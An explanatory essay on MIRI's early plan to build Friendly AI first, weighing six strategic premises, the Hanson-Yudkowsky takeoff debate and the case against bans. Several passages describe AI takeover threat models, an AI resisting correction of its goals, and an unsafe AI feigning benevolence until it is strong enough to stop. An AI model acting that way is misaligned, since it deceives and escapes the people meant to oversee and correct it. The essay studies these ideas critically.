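# The race to build Friendly AI before unfriendly AI: the strategic arguments and their weaknesses

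## Friendly AI, seed AI and the plan to build one first

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humanity, even after it becomes far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, set out the idea in 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For more than a decade, he and many of the institute's supporters held that someone would build a machine able to improve itself beyond human control, so a careful group had to build a safe one first. The plan had critics from early on. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) returned to an objection he first made in 2004, when he suggested that the institute put more of its resources into publicising the danger and finding ways to raise human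 intelligence. By 2025 the institute had dropped the plan, and MIRI (2024) was calling on governments to suspend frontier AI research.

### The terms

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* uses a working definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Shane Legg, who defines it as how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. The range matters most, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not very intelligent by this definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do, and superintelligence is an AI far above any human in nearly every field.

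The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting machine intelligence to grow quickly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

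The first step follows mostly from Good's definition, since a machine that outdoes humans at everything outdoes them at engineering. The definition does not guarantee an explosion, because the redesigning could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Good's forecast was also wrong, since he thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

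Two of Good's remarks foreshadow the later plan. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also qualified his line about the last invention, which Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*, by adding that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky tried to turn this proviso, which Good had covered in half a sentence, into an engineering problem.

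*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a variant of Good's machine called a seed AI, which programmers design to understand and repeatedly improve itself. Good's process begins with a machine more intelligent than any human, whereas a seed AI may begin well below human intelligence. Yudkowsky's nearest precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that consisted largely of rules of thumb, some of which rewrote other rules. Many of the rewritten rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. Eurisko had no general intelligence, and Yudkowsky considered it a first attempt at a seed AI, though one that fell far short.

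Yudkowsky expected a successful seed AI to go through a "hard takeoff", from human level or lower to superintelligence within days or hours. This was partly engineering caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume few cars, he wrote, but the bridge's designer should assume many heavy lorries, and a safety designer should likewise plan for the fastest takeoff. He also believed that a fast takeoff was the most likely one. Planning for a hard takeoff as a precaution doesn't require that belief, but the plan to be first depends on it, because only a very fast takeoff gives the first machine what he called "nearly absolute physical power over our world". If progress is slow enough for several projects to stay roughly level, coming first is much less of an advantage.

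Yudkowsky described the field of Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He split the work into three problems: content, or getting particular decisions right; acquisition, or building an AI that can learn what is right; and structure, or building one whose goals favour that learning. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and he focused mostly on it because he assumed the programmers would make mistakes.

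An AI whose goals are correct by definition has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them. To avoid this, Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about its own goals. It would hold them as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and treat the programmers' statements as evidence about it. A correction from a programmer would then help the AI towards its goal.

Yudkowsky intended the grown AI to refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from a stranger, so it would not be an obedient tool. He thought the likely outcome was a "Sysop", a superintelligence serving as a kind of operating system for all the matter in the solar system, under which nobody could kill or injure anyone without their consent. But he insisted that the AI would have to work out for itself whether this was a good idea, and that the programmers had no say in it. Later writers call an AI like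 this, which acts on its own judgement across the whole world, a sovereign AI.

An unfriendly AI need not be malicious. In Yudkowsky's stock example, an AI is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then open. It converts the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way, because more computing power serves its goal and nothing in the goal counts against using up the Earth. He recalled hearing a version of the story from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky argued that spite and the love of power are intricate products of evolution and are extremely unlikely to appear in source code by themselves. By the same reasoning, kindness will not appear by itself either, so somebody has to put it there. Yet in 2001 he complained that people brought up stories of literal-minded machines far more often than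 their probability and severity deserved, which is odd given what he came to believe.

His glossary also gave the word a wider sense, in which an AI was "unFriendly" if its makers had not used Friendly AI design principles. That sense covers nearly every AI project, including harmless ones. More commonly, "unFriendly AI" means a powerful AI whose goals are not those of a Friendly AI, whether or not anyone intended harm. If the slogan about getting there first uses the wider sense, it implies that everyone who works by another method is a threat.

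### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000 and founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July of that year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He used "Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human. By MIRI's own account, he and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, there would be no reason to wait, because a machine more intelligent than its makers would also be more moral.

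The institute has also described its origins differently. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), by its then executive director Luke Muehlhauser, says the institute was founded on the premise that creating Friendly AI would be valuable, and leaves out acceleration. Yudkowsky's account in *Creating Friendly AI*, published within a year of the founding, is closer to Muehlhauser's. He wrote that the institute existed because Friendly AI was the best technological challenge to take on first.

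The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In 2001 Yudkowsky already thought designers had to build benevolence into AI, but he still wanted to build it quickly. He advised people who wanted to influence technology to pick the one they liked and speed it up, and reported that the institute had "launched a Friendly AI project".

At the end of 2002, Yudkowsky decided to stop trying to build AI before he knew it would be safe. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He had argued carefully for going ahead without full knowledge and had told himself that he was allowing for the risk of a basic mistake. Even after he took up Friendly AI, failure had not felt like a real possibility to him. He concluded that he should have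 refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. In practice, that meant saying "I'm not ready" to write code. By his account, saying this greatly lowered a person's standing among AGI researchers, who respected working programs or at least a start-up that promised some.

He gave this account six years later to explain how he came to his views, so hindsight may have shaped it. But it is unflattering to him, and it matches MIRI's timeline, which dates the turn to the safety problem to between 2000 and 2003.

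The institute then spent much of its time on work other than AI design. Between 2006 and 2012, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI that grew into the community site LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013, when it took its new name, the institute turned to mathematical research on the foundations of the problem and held workshops for outside researchers.

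### Whether the institute meant to build it itself

Wei Dai's 2025 post first described the old plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected, and Wei Dai changed the wording to building a "world-altering" Friendly AI. The disagreement matters because an institute that intends to act for the whole world needs much more justification than one that studies a problem so that others can solve it.

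Yudkowsky's own words are the best evidence for the stronger reading. In a talk posted online in 2011, he said his job at the institute was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He gave the founders' reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." He described building as the core of the work, and drawing attention to the problem and encouraging others to work on it as further concerns.

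The institute softened its official wording two years later, when it revised its bylaws in early 2013. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed that its mission was to do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser called this a compromise. He hoped the institute would never need to build such an intelligence, and noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of building one first. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI in particular creating Friendly AI, "or at least, a functional equivalent".

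In October 2013, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky called a meeting with MIRI because he and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and the future Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, doubted the institute's strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He adds that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but that it would have to happen in a project that had treated safety as seriously as he did from the ground up. He had little hope of approaching another team on the brink of disaster and handing it results that would make its AI safe. Karnofsky asked outright whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about its own Friendly AI or about producing research for everyone, which suggests that the institute's behaviour had not made the answer plain.

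Habryka bases his case on that behaviour. In a comment under Wei Dai's post, he wrote that he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and that throughout that time the plan had seemed to him to have three parts: make technical progress on alignment (the later name for the Friendly AI problem), build a large public field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would one day make the decisions. Older documents partly support him. The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan states the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", and that sentence doesn't mention who would create it. Muehlhauser also told Karnofsky that the institute had been busy with strategy research, community building and rationality training for most of its history.

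But Habryka's decade begins after the period in dispute. He said he could not speak for what happened twelve years earlier, and that he had a weaker understanding of the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential by default. After rereading the old discussions, he also granted that people at the time had argued for "just going and building it". Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thought that a narrower version of the plan continued after 2013, in which a limited "task AI" would carry out one decisive "pivotal act".

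On this evidence, Yudkowsky intended until at least 2013 for his institute or a close ally to build the first superintelligence, and he was the institute's most influential figure. His colleagues were less committed to this plan, and in 2013 they described it in writing as a last resort. Very little of the institute's daily work involved building anything. Wei Dai's criticism therefore addresses a real plan, though the institute never came close to carrying it out.

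### Two meanings of "race"

The old slogan about racing to build Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one can mean working as fast as possible or finishing before somebody else. In the arguments that followed Wei Dai's 2025 post, one safety researcher defended it only in the first sense. The researcher was hurrying to solve the alignment problem, but said OpenAI was trying to beat other people: "My race is cooperative, their race is adversarial." The researcher saw no conflict between this kind of race and trying to ban unsafe AI in the meantime, since a ban could buy time but the final answer had to come from technical work.

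If another careful team solves the problem sooner, someone who wants to be first has lost, but someone who only wants it solved quickly has gained and would have been glad to share results along the way.

An opponent in the same exchange replied that even if Friendly AI has to come before unfriendly AI, it doesn't follow that building it should be plan A and get more effort than persuading others to build safely. The opponent also described the early MIRI as adversarial, saying it kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build superintelligence. The charge about trust is close to what Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in 2013. The charge about closed research fits MIRI's later years of confidentiality better than 2013, when it was inviting outsiders to its workshops.

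Even a team willing to cooperate has to build Friendly AI before someone else builds unfriendly AI. In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg argued that a team following Yudkowsky's strategy was unlikely to be first. As Legg understood it, the strategy was to solve Friendliness and only then build a powerful AGI. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than it would take somebody else to build a powerful AGI, and he doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete design to work on. Another commenter replied that there was no point in finishing sooner with a machine not known to be safe, because beating the other risks matters only to someone who has a better outcome to offer.

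Yudkowsky had already taken that commenter's side in his essay. He wrote that he too had once said careless projects would win if the careful ones paused. He had come to think that people who said this found losing to a rival more real than killing everyone by their own mistake. Even the best of the candidate projects could still be fatal because, as he put it, "I was not being graded on a curve". He stopped using rivalry as an excuse for launching an AI he did not understand, but he still wanted to build an AI. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

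## The case for building Friendly AI first, premise by premise

Legg's doubt about who would finish first concerns one step of a longer argument. Yudkowsky and his colleagues spread that argument over several papers between 2001 and 2010, and its steps come to six premises:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence unless something prevents it.
2. A superintelligence will be unfriendly by default.
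3. The first superintelligence settles the outcome for everyone.
4. No prohibition can hold for good.
5. A careful group can solve the problem of Friendliness before anyone builds an unfriendly superintelligence.
6. Extra money and talent do more good on this problem than elsewhere.

The first four premises imply that humanity's future depends on whoever builds the first superintelligence. The fifth is that a careful group has a chance of building a good one, and the sixth turns the argument into advice for donors and researchers. People who accept only some of the premises arrive at quite different plans. If the first superintelligence doesn't determine humanity's future, it may be enough for most builders to be careful. If it does, but nobody can solve Friendliness in time, the remaining hope is a ban that lasts long enough to matter. MIRI's position is now close to this.

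### Premises 1 and 2: superintelligence is coming, and it is unfriendly by default

In 2001 Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line on a graph, far above human level but sinking as computers get faster. Peaks below the line represent the best AI projects of the day. AI arrives when the line reaches the tallest peak, even if researchers have become no smarter. With enough computing power, any good programmer could build an AI, and with vastly more, one could appear by accident.

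Yudkowsky (2008) restated the premise on a longer timescale in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He found it implausible that humans would continue for thousands or millions of years without any mind exceeding the present limit on intelligence.

The premise is hard to deny over millions of years, but it gives little guidance about this decade. The institute conceded in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI, so nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades. It argued only that the field's past failures did not guarantee future ones, and that a safety plan should allow for an early date. MIRI has since become much more definite, saying in *The Problem* that it would be uncomfortable ruling out an AI more capable than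 any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if one were still two decades away.

The first argument for the second premise is that almost any goal would give an AI a use for resources people need to live, as in the Riemann hypothesis story. Yudkowsky and colleagues also expected a mind to protect its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI with bad goals would refuse to have them corrected.

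*What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which lists Yudkowsky's positions without arguing for them, describes how the default case might unfold. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI that can modify itself. Some of the changes it makes to improve its abilities also alter its goals by accident. Eventually it learns to ensure that further changes preserve its goals, and whatever goals it has by then become permanent. On this account, an AI whose goals start close to what the researchers wanted could still end up with different ones.

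Critics complain mainly about the evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They had expected evidence for the title's claim but found vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. The 2010 paper is open to a similar charge, since it warns that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. If so, safe and unsafe AIs would behave alike in testing, and good behaviour would be very weak evidence against the premise. Other evidence, such as inspection of a system's internal workings, could still bear on it, but anyone who was highly confident in the premise in 2010 was relying almost entirely on argument.

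What an AI is like by default also depends on how people build it. The early papers described a designer picking one mind from an enormous space of possible minds, nearly all indifferent to people. Companies now train their systems on huge amounts of human writing, so the systems pick up human concepts. This makes a random pick from all possible minds a poor model, but it doesn't refute the premise, because a system can understand what people value without caring about it.

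In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog EconLog, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the nightmare of unfriendly AI should be so much more compelling than the many other nightmares about the future that don't trouble the same people. Yudkowsky replied by breaking the case into propositions, including that a very intelligent mind can have almost any goal and that gathering resources helps achieve most goals, and asked which ones Caplan denied. That is a reasonable way to find the disagreement, but a person can find every proposition plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because small doubts about each one add up.

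### Premise 3: the first one settles the outcome

Yudkowsky gave an early argument for this premise in 2001. Suppose every new superintelligence runs its own territory. One after another turns out well, until one is an aggressor and takes over everyone who has no superintelligence to protect them. If each newcomer has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that a hundred arrive without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it keeps falling as more arrive. Impregnable defences would create a different problem, since a tyrant could torture trillions of victims behind them and nobody could intervene. He therefore expected a Sysop, a single system underlying all the others. However, the calculation assumes that the odds stay the same no matter how many good superintelligences are already there to defend against an aggressor.

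Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter makes a more careful case than *Creating Friendly AI*. He announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people who linked to the earlier work to link to the chapter instead. One section sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. Yudkowsky considered such strategies unworkable and noted that people propose them anyway. A majoritarian strategy needs support from most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. It can succeed, but it usually takes decades and some luck, and history books omit the many movements that failed. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place. Yudkowsky wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than pushing through a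 global political change.

The right kind of strategy for AI depends on what a single AI can do to the world, and on his view people can no more choose this than they can choose the speed of light. The chapter sets out four possibilities:

| What AI turns out to be like | Kind of strategy | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian | Most AIs are Friendly |
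| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Local and easy | Somebody builds one Friendly AI |
| The first AI past some threshold can exterminate humanity if it is unfriendly, and can protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly | Local and very difficult | The first AI past the threshold is Friendly |
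| A single AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly ones do, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous and impossible | Every AI ever built is Friendly |

Yudkowsky planned for the difficult local case, in which somebody has to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. He gave three examples of thresholds that could create this situation. An AI might begin improving itself so fast that it reached superintelligence within weeks. It might invent nanotechnology six hours before its nearest rival and use that time to shut the rival down. Or it might take over the internet's computers and keep everyone else off them.

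In the first example, each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement starts a chain that eventually stops, with an average total length of 1/(1 − *k*). That average is about 1,667 improvements when *k* is 0.9994, but the expected total is infinite when *k* is 1.0006. Yudkowsky took the second figure from the first nuclear reactor, where a similarly small margin separated a reaction that died out from one that kept growing. A project could therefore work for years with little to show and then speed up abruptly after one modest advance.

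This model shows that a sudden jump is possible, not that it is likely. It keeps *k* constant, while in most research the easy discoveries come first and *k* falls as they run out. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged both pressures in 2010. They still expected rapid growth, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the right software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

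Yudkowsky kept to his 2001 advice to design for the fastest takeoff. He thought that if no sudden jump came, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly. This is a good argument about how to design an AI, but it works less well for the organisation building one, because a group that has spent years preparing to be first may have made few of the allies that this switch would require.

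### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project can leap ahead

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the premise with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them over many rounds, keeping the best results to itself until its costs are so low that it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that by his count only three such bursts in history had been big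 and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a threshold.

Hanson then offered a real case, that of the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that built them. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a small group could ever get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one should have. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it unusually productive even at improving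 tools.

Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. If AI develops in the same way, a project that cuts itself off from the community misses most of the improvements.

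Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap tends to grow when competitors start with unequal resources, when one win makes the next easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need one another's products. The form of life that survives on Earth seems to have wiped out every other form, the widest possible gap. Farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily than before, which he took as a good sign. He added that people who fear a single winner should promote whatever keeps competitors close together.

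Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, most importantly with what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He used this, together with the advantage that earlier wins give, to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but people still had to do the thinking, and their brains didn't change. An AI that improved its own ability to think would be working on the bottleneck itself. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than teams of people with tools.

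Near the end of the debate, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky said he expected a takeoff that humans would call fast, but that his core argument would still hold if it took two years. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. On a logarithmic scale that starts at a single step, those numbers are close together, so he thought it would be a coincidence if the takeoff lasted between a week and a century.

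Hanson answered in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unprecedented. The premise depends mostly on a claim about machines if takeoff lasts a week. A two-year takeoff also requires people to keep the project secret, which is much easier to doubt.

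Another commenter objected that self-improvement is already common and comes in limited pieces. A program that learns to speed up one kind of loop can apply the trick to its own code, but it benefits from doing so only once. The commenter expected machines to take over the work of improving machines bit by bit, with people still reviewing the code for a long time. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point about compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer, which can optimise themselves once and then stop. He expected an AI that could keep finding new kinds of improvement to be different.

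Hanson and Yudkowsky may also have been talking partly about different periods, as the economist James Miller suggested in a comment under *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate. Hanson was describing the years after people first copy human brains into computers, when he expected no group to dominate. Yudkowsky was describing the arrival of superintelligence. If a long time separates the two, both could be right, but competition would then not protect people once superintelligence arrived.

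### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

Hanson's picture of competitors staying close together fits the present AI industry quite well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. But the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, so one of them could have a lead that outsiders can't see.

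The evidence on recursivity favours Yudkowsky more. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, which Engelbart's tools never did. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

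Fast growth doesn't by itself produce a single winner. Suppose a leader's research ability doubles every three months and a rival follows three months behind. The leader then stays twice as capable as the rival. The ratio grows only if the rival falls further behind in time or the doubling time shortens.

Doublings do come closer together when ability feeds back strongly into the speed of research. In the simplest version, the growth rate of ability *x* is proportional to *x* itself, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ax*². The solution is *x* = 1/(*a*(*T* − *t*)), which rises without limit as *t* approaches some date *T*. A leader with a head start of *L* is ahead by a factor of (*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*). With a head start of 13 weeks, this factor is only 1.25 a year before *T*, but it reaches 2 at 13 weeks before *T* and 14 at one week before. Physical limits would stop any real process before *T*,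 but the example shows how companies could look evenly matched until shortly before one pulled away.

So far there is no clear sign of this. An average doubling time over less than a year can't show whether the doublings are coming closer together. Choosing experiments is also only part of research, and a laboratory that chooses them twice as well still has to wait for them to finish.

The third premise is therefore weaker, but not refuted. No obscure project has leapt ahead, and progress has depended on large staffs, shared methods and a lot of hardware, as Hanson would have expected. But Yudkowsky's example of the six-hour lead doesn't require a wide gap between competitors. If crossing some threshold lets one project stop all the others, close competition only makes the winner harder to predict. The premise is also less useful as a reason to support a small, careful group, because the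 likely winners are now large companies.

### Premise 4: no prohibition can hold for good

The last part of *Creating Friendly AI* moves from design to policy and contains most of the early case for the remaining premises. Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign.

Relinquishment means agreeing never to develop a technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed it for several technologies in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide ban should first try to get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He allowed that a ban might keep something like human cloning rare, and cloning has to become widespread before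 it changes society much. But a ban on AI would have to prevent its invention everywhere, even as cheaper computing brought it within reach of uncooperative states, then smaller factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement".

On this view, a failed ban does more harm than no ban. It drives research out of sight, stops careful researchers from spreading what they know, and gives the lead to people who care less about safety. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point reasoned similarly when the philosopher David Chalmers talked to them about the intelligence explosion. According to a passage from Chalmers in the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

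Yudkowsky used a numerical example to show why bans attract people. In it, a ban has a 5% chance of removing all danger and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk of extinction, while trying to build Friendly AI carries a 20% risk. People may prefer the ban, even though its total risk is far higher, at 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). The comparison depends on the 20% figure. If trying to build Friendly AI also carried a 90% risk, the ban would be slightly better. The case against prohibition therefore relies on the premise that somebody can solve Friendliness.

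He objected to regulation for other reasons. He expected the most advanced projects to have the best researchers, who would also be the most likely to understand Friendliness. A review board would therefore help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it would impose its own ideas on all the others. He thought lawmakers would favour rules that sounded absolute, such as unbreakable laws for robots, which he considered useless. He also thought no inspector could verify the things that matter. He argued that a law can make a programmer write code that looks well organised without making the programmer understand good organisation. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing.

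The premise is weakest in the phrase "for good". Perhaps no ban can last forever, but one lasting thirty years could change who builds the first superintelligence and how much they know by then. Yudkowsky judged that a delay of a few years wasn't worth letting an uncooperative state build one first, but that judgement depends on how long the delay lasts and who would break the ban. His forecast of cheap, hidden AI has held up poorly so far. A quarter of a century later, the most capable systems still need enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than computers in a basement.

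Some people who would welcome a delay still defend the premise. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* wrote that people can and should try to slow things down, but that someone will eventually build superintelligence. The commenter expected that if a careful international project paused to wait for the world's agreement, somebody else would build it in the meantime.

### Premise 5: a careful group can solve Friendliness in time

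The 2001 analysis compares Friendly AI with its two main competitors, the growth of computing power and the projects that ignore Friendliness. Faster computers make AI easier to build, because brute force can replace insight. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think they make Friendliness easier, since it depends on understanding, design and what the programmers teach the AI. Every year of faster computers therefore lowers the skill needed to build some AI and leaves the skill needed for a Friendly one where it was. He concluded that the best time to create Friendly AI was soon after AI first became possible, while only the ablest researchers could manage it. (Whether work towards Friendly AI also brings the unfriendly kind closer is a separate dispute.)

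He thought a careful project could keep up with careless ones because Friendliness would add little to the work. He predicted that even a project rushing towards superintelligence would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly. If so, differences in funding and talent would matter more than the delay caused by working on Friendliness.

He made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI required. Builders could then use a process like evolution to search for a working design. Friendliness would be harder to achieve that way and would take up most of the programmers' time, so a project that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred.

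That exception is closer to what happened than his main forecast. Today's leading systems are trained by an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody designs the result piece by piece. Yudkowsky warned in the 2008 chapter that users of neural networks could not see how a network reached its decisions, and that the people who had refined the technique had not been thinking about Friendliness. In his worst case, mature and widely available methods would combine to produce an unfriendly AI, but nobody could use them to build a Friendly one without redoing thirty years of research.

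The institute had little positive evidence. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues could cite theoretical toy systems such as the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. They hoped to extend such models step by step to less idealised conditions. The paper doesn't estimate how long this would take, so it can't show that the work would be finished in time.

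The most damaging verdict on this premise came from Yudkowsky, who had argued for it longest and then stopped believing it. Kraus (2025), in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Lawfare, recalls a post from 1 April 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but he opened it by declaring it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". His later work has been consistent with that statement, though other researchers are more hopeful.

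### Premise 6: extra resources do the most good here

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that AI should take priority over other dangerous technologies because success with AI would do more to help with the others. A Friendly AI could help people handle nanotechnology, for instance by working on defences and refusing to work on weapons. Safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe, and might make it more dangerous by providing faster computers. On this argument, AI should come first even if nanotechnology is the greater threat.

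Selective support was his way of acting on this ranking. Bans and regulations achieve nothing until their supporters have the political power to impose them. Support for a favoured technology does a little good from the first donation, and each new supporter adds to it.

But a donor can't judge the value of another dollar from a ranking of problems. That value depends on how much the dollar changes the chance of success, and funding a project with almost no prospect of finishing first might change it very little. Publicising the danger, as Wei Dai had suggested in 2004, could have done more good even if every other premise was true.

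The institute's own papers don't support an unlimited version of the premise. Yudkowsky predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered ten million dollars for Friendly AI research, thousands of scientists would rewrite their grant applications to mention it without becoming interested in the problem. He feared that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would at first produce mostly noise, and he preferred multi-year grants for talented young scientists who already cared about the problem. Two years later, he and his colleagues listed Friendly AI theory as only one of four kinds of work whose benefits would build up over time, along with research on safe copies of human brains, models of AI risk, and better institutions, including ways to avoid an arms race. These are good reasons to fund a small research programme patiently, but much weaker reasons to race.

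### Six premises at 80% each

Suppose someone gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 to the power of 6, or about 26%. At 90% each, the chance is 53%, and at 95% it is 74%. A person could therefore agree with every premise and still think the whole argument is probably wrong.

Defenders reject this calculation. Yudkowsky later named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fourth should be higher. Similarly, anyone who becomes convinced that no ban can hold has less reason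 to doubt that someone will build a superintelligence. If the first premise has an 80% chance and each later one has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance that all the premises are true is 47%.

A list of stages can also obscure the different ways a stage could come about. The 2008 chapter gives three ways the first AI might come to dominate, and the third premise needs only one of them. If the three were independent and each had a 40% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 78%.

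The argument keeps some of its value when one premise fails. If the first superintelligence doesn't settle everything, for example, research on Friendliness is still useful to the many projects that will need it. Even a 26% chance that the argument is sound would justify a good deal of effort, because everyone's survival is at stake, though the same reasoning applies to rival plans with a similar chance of being right.

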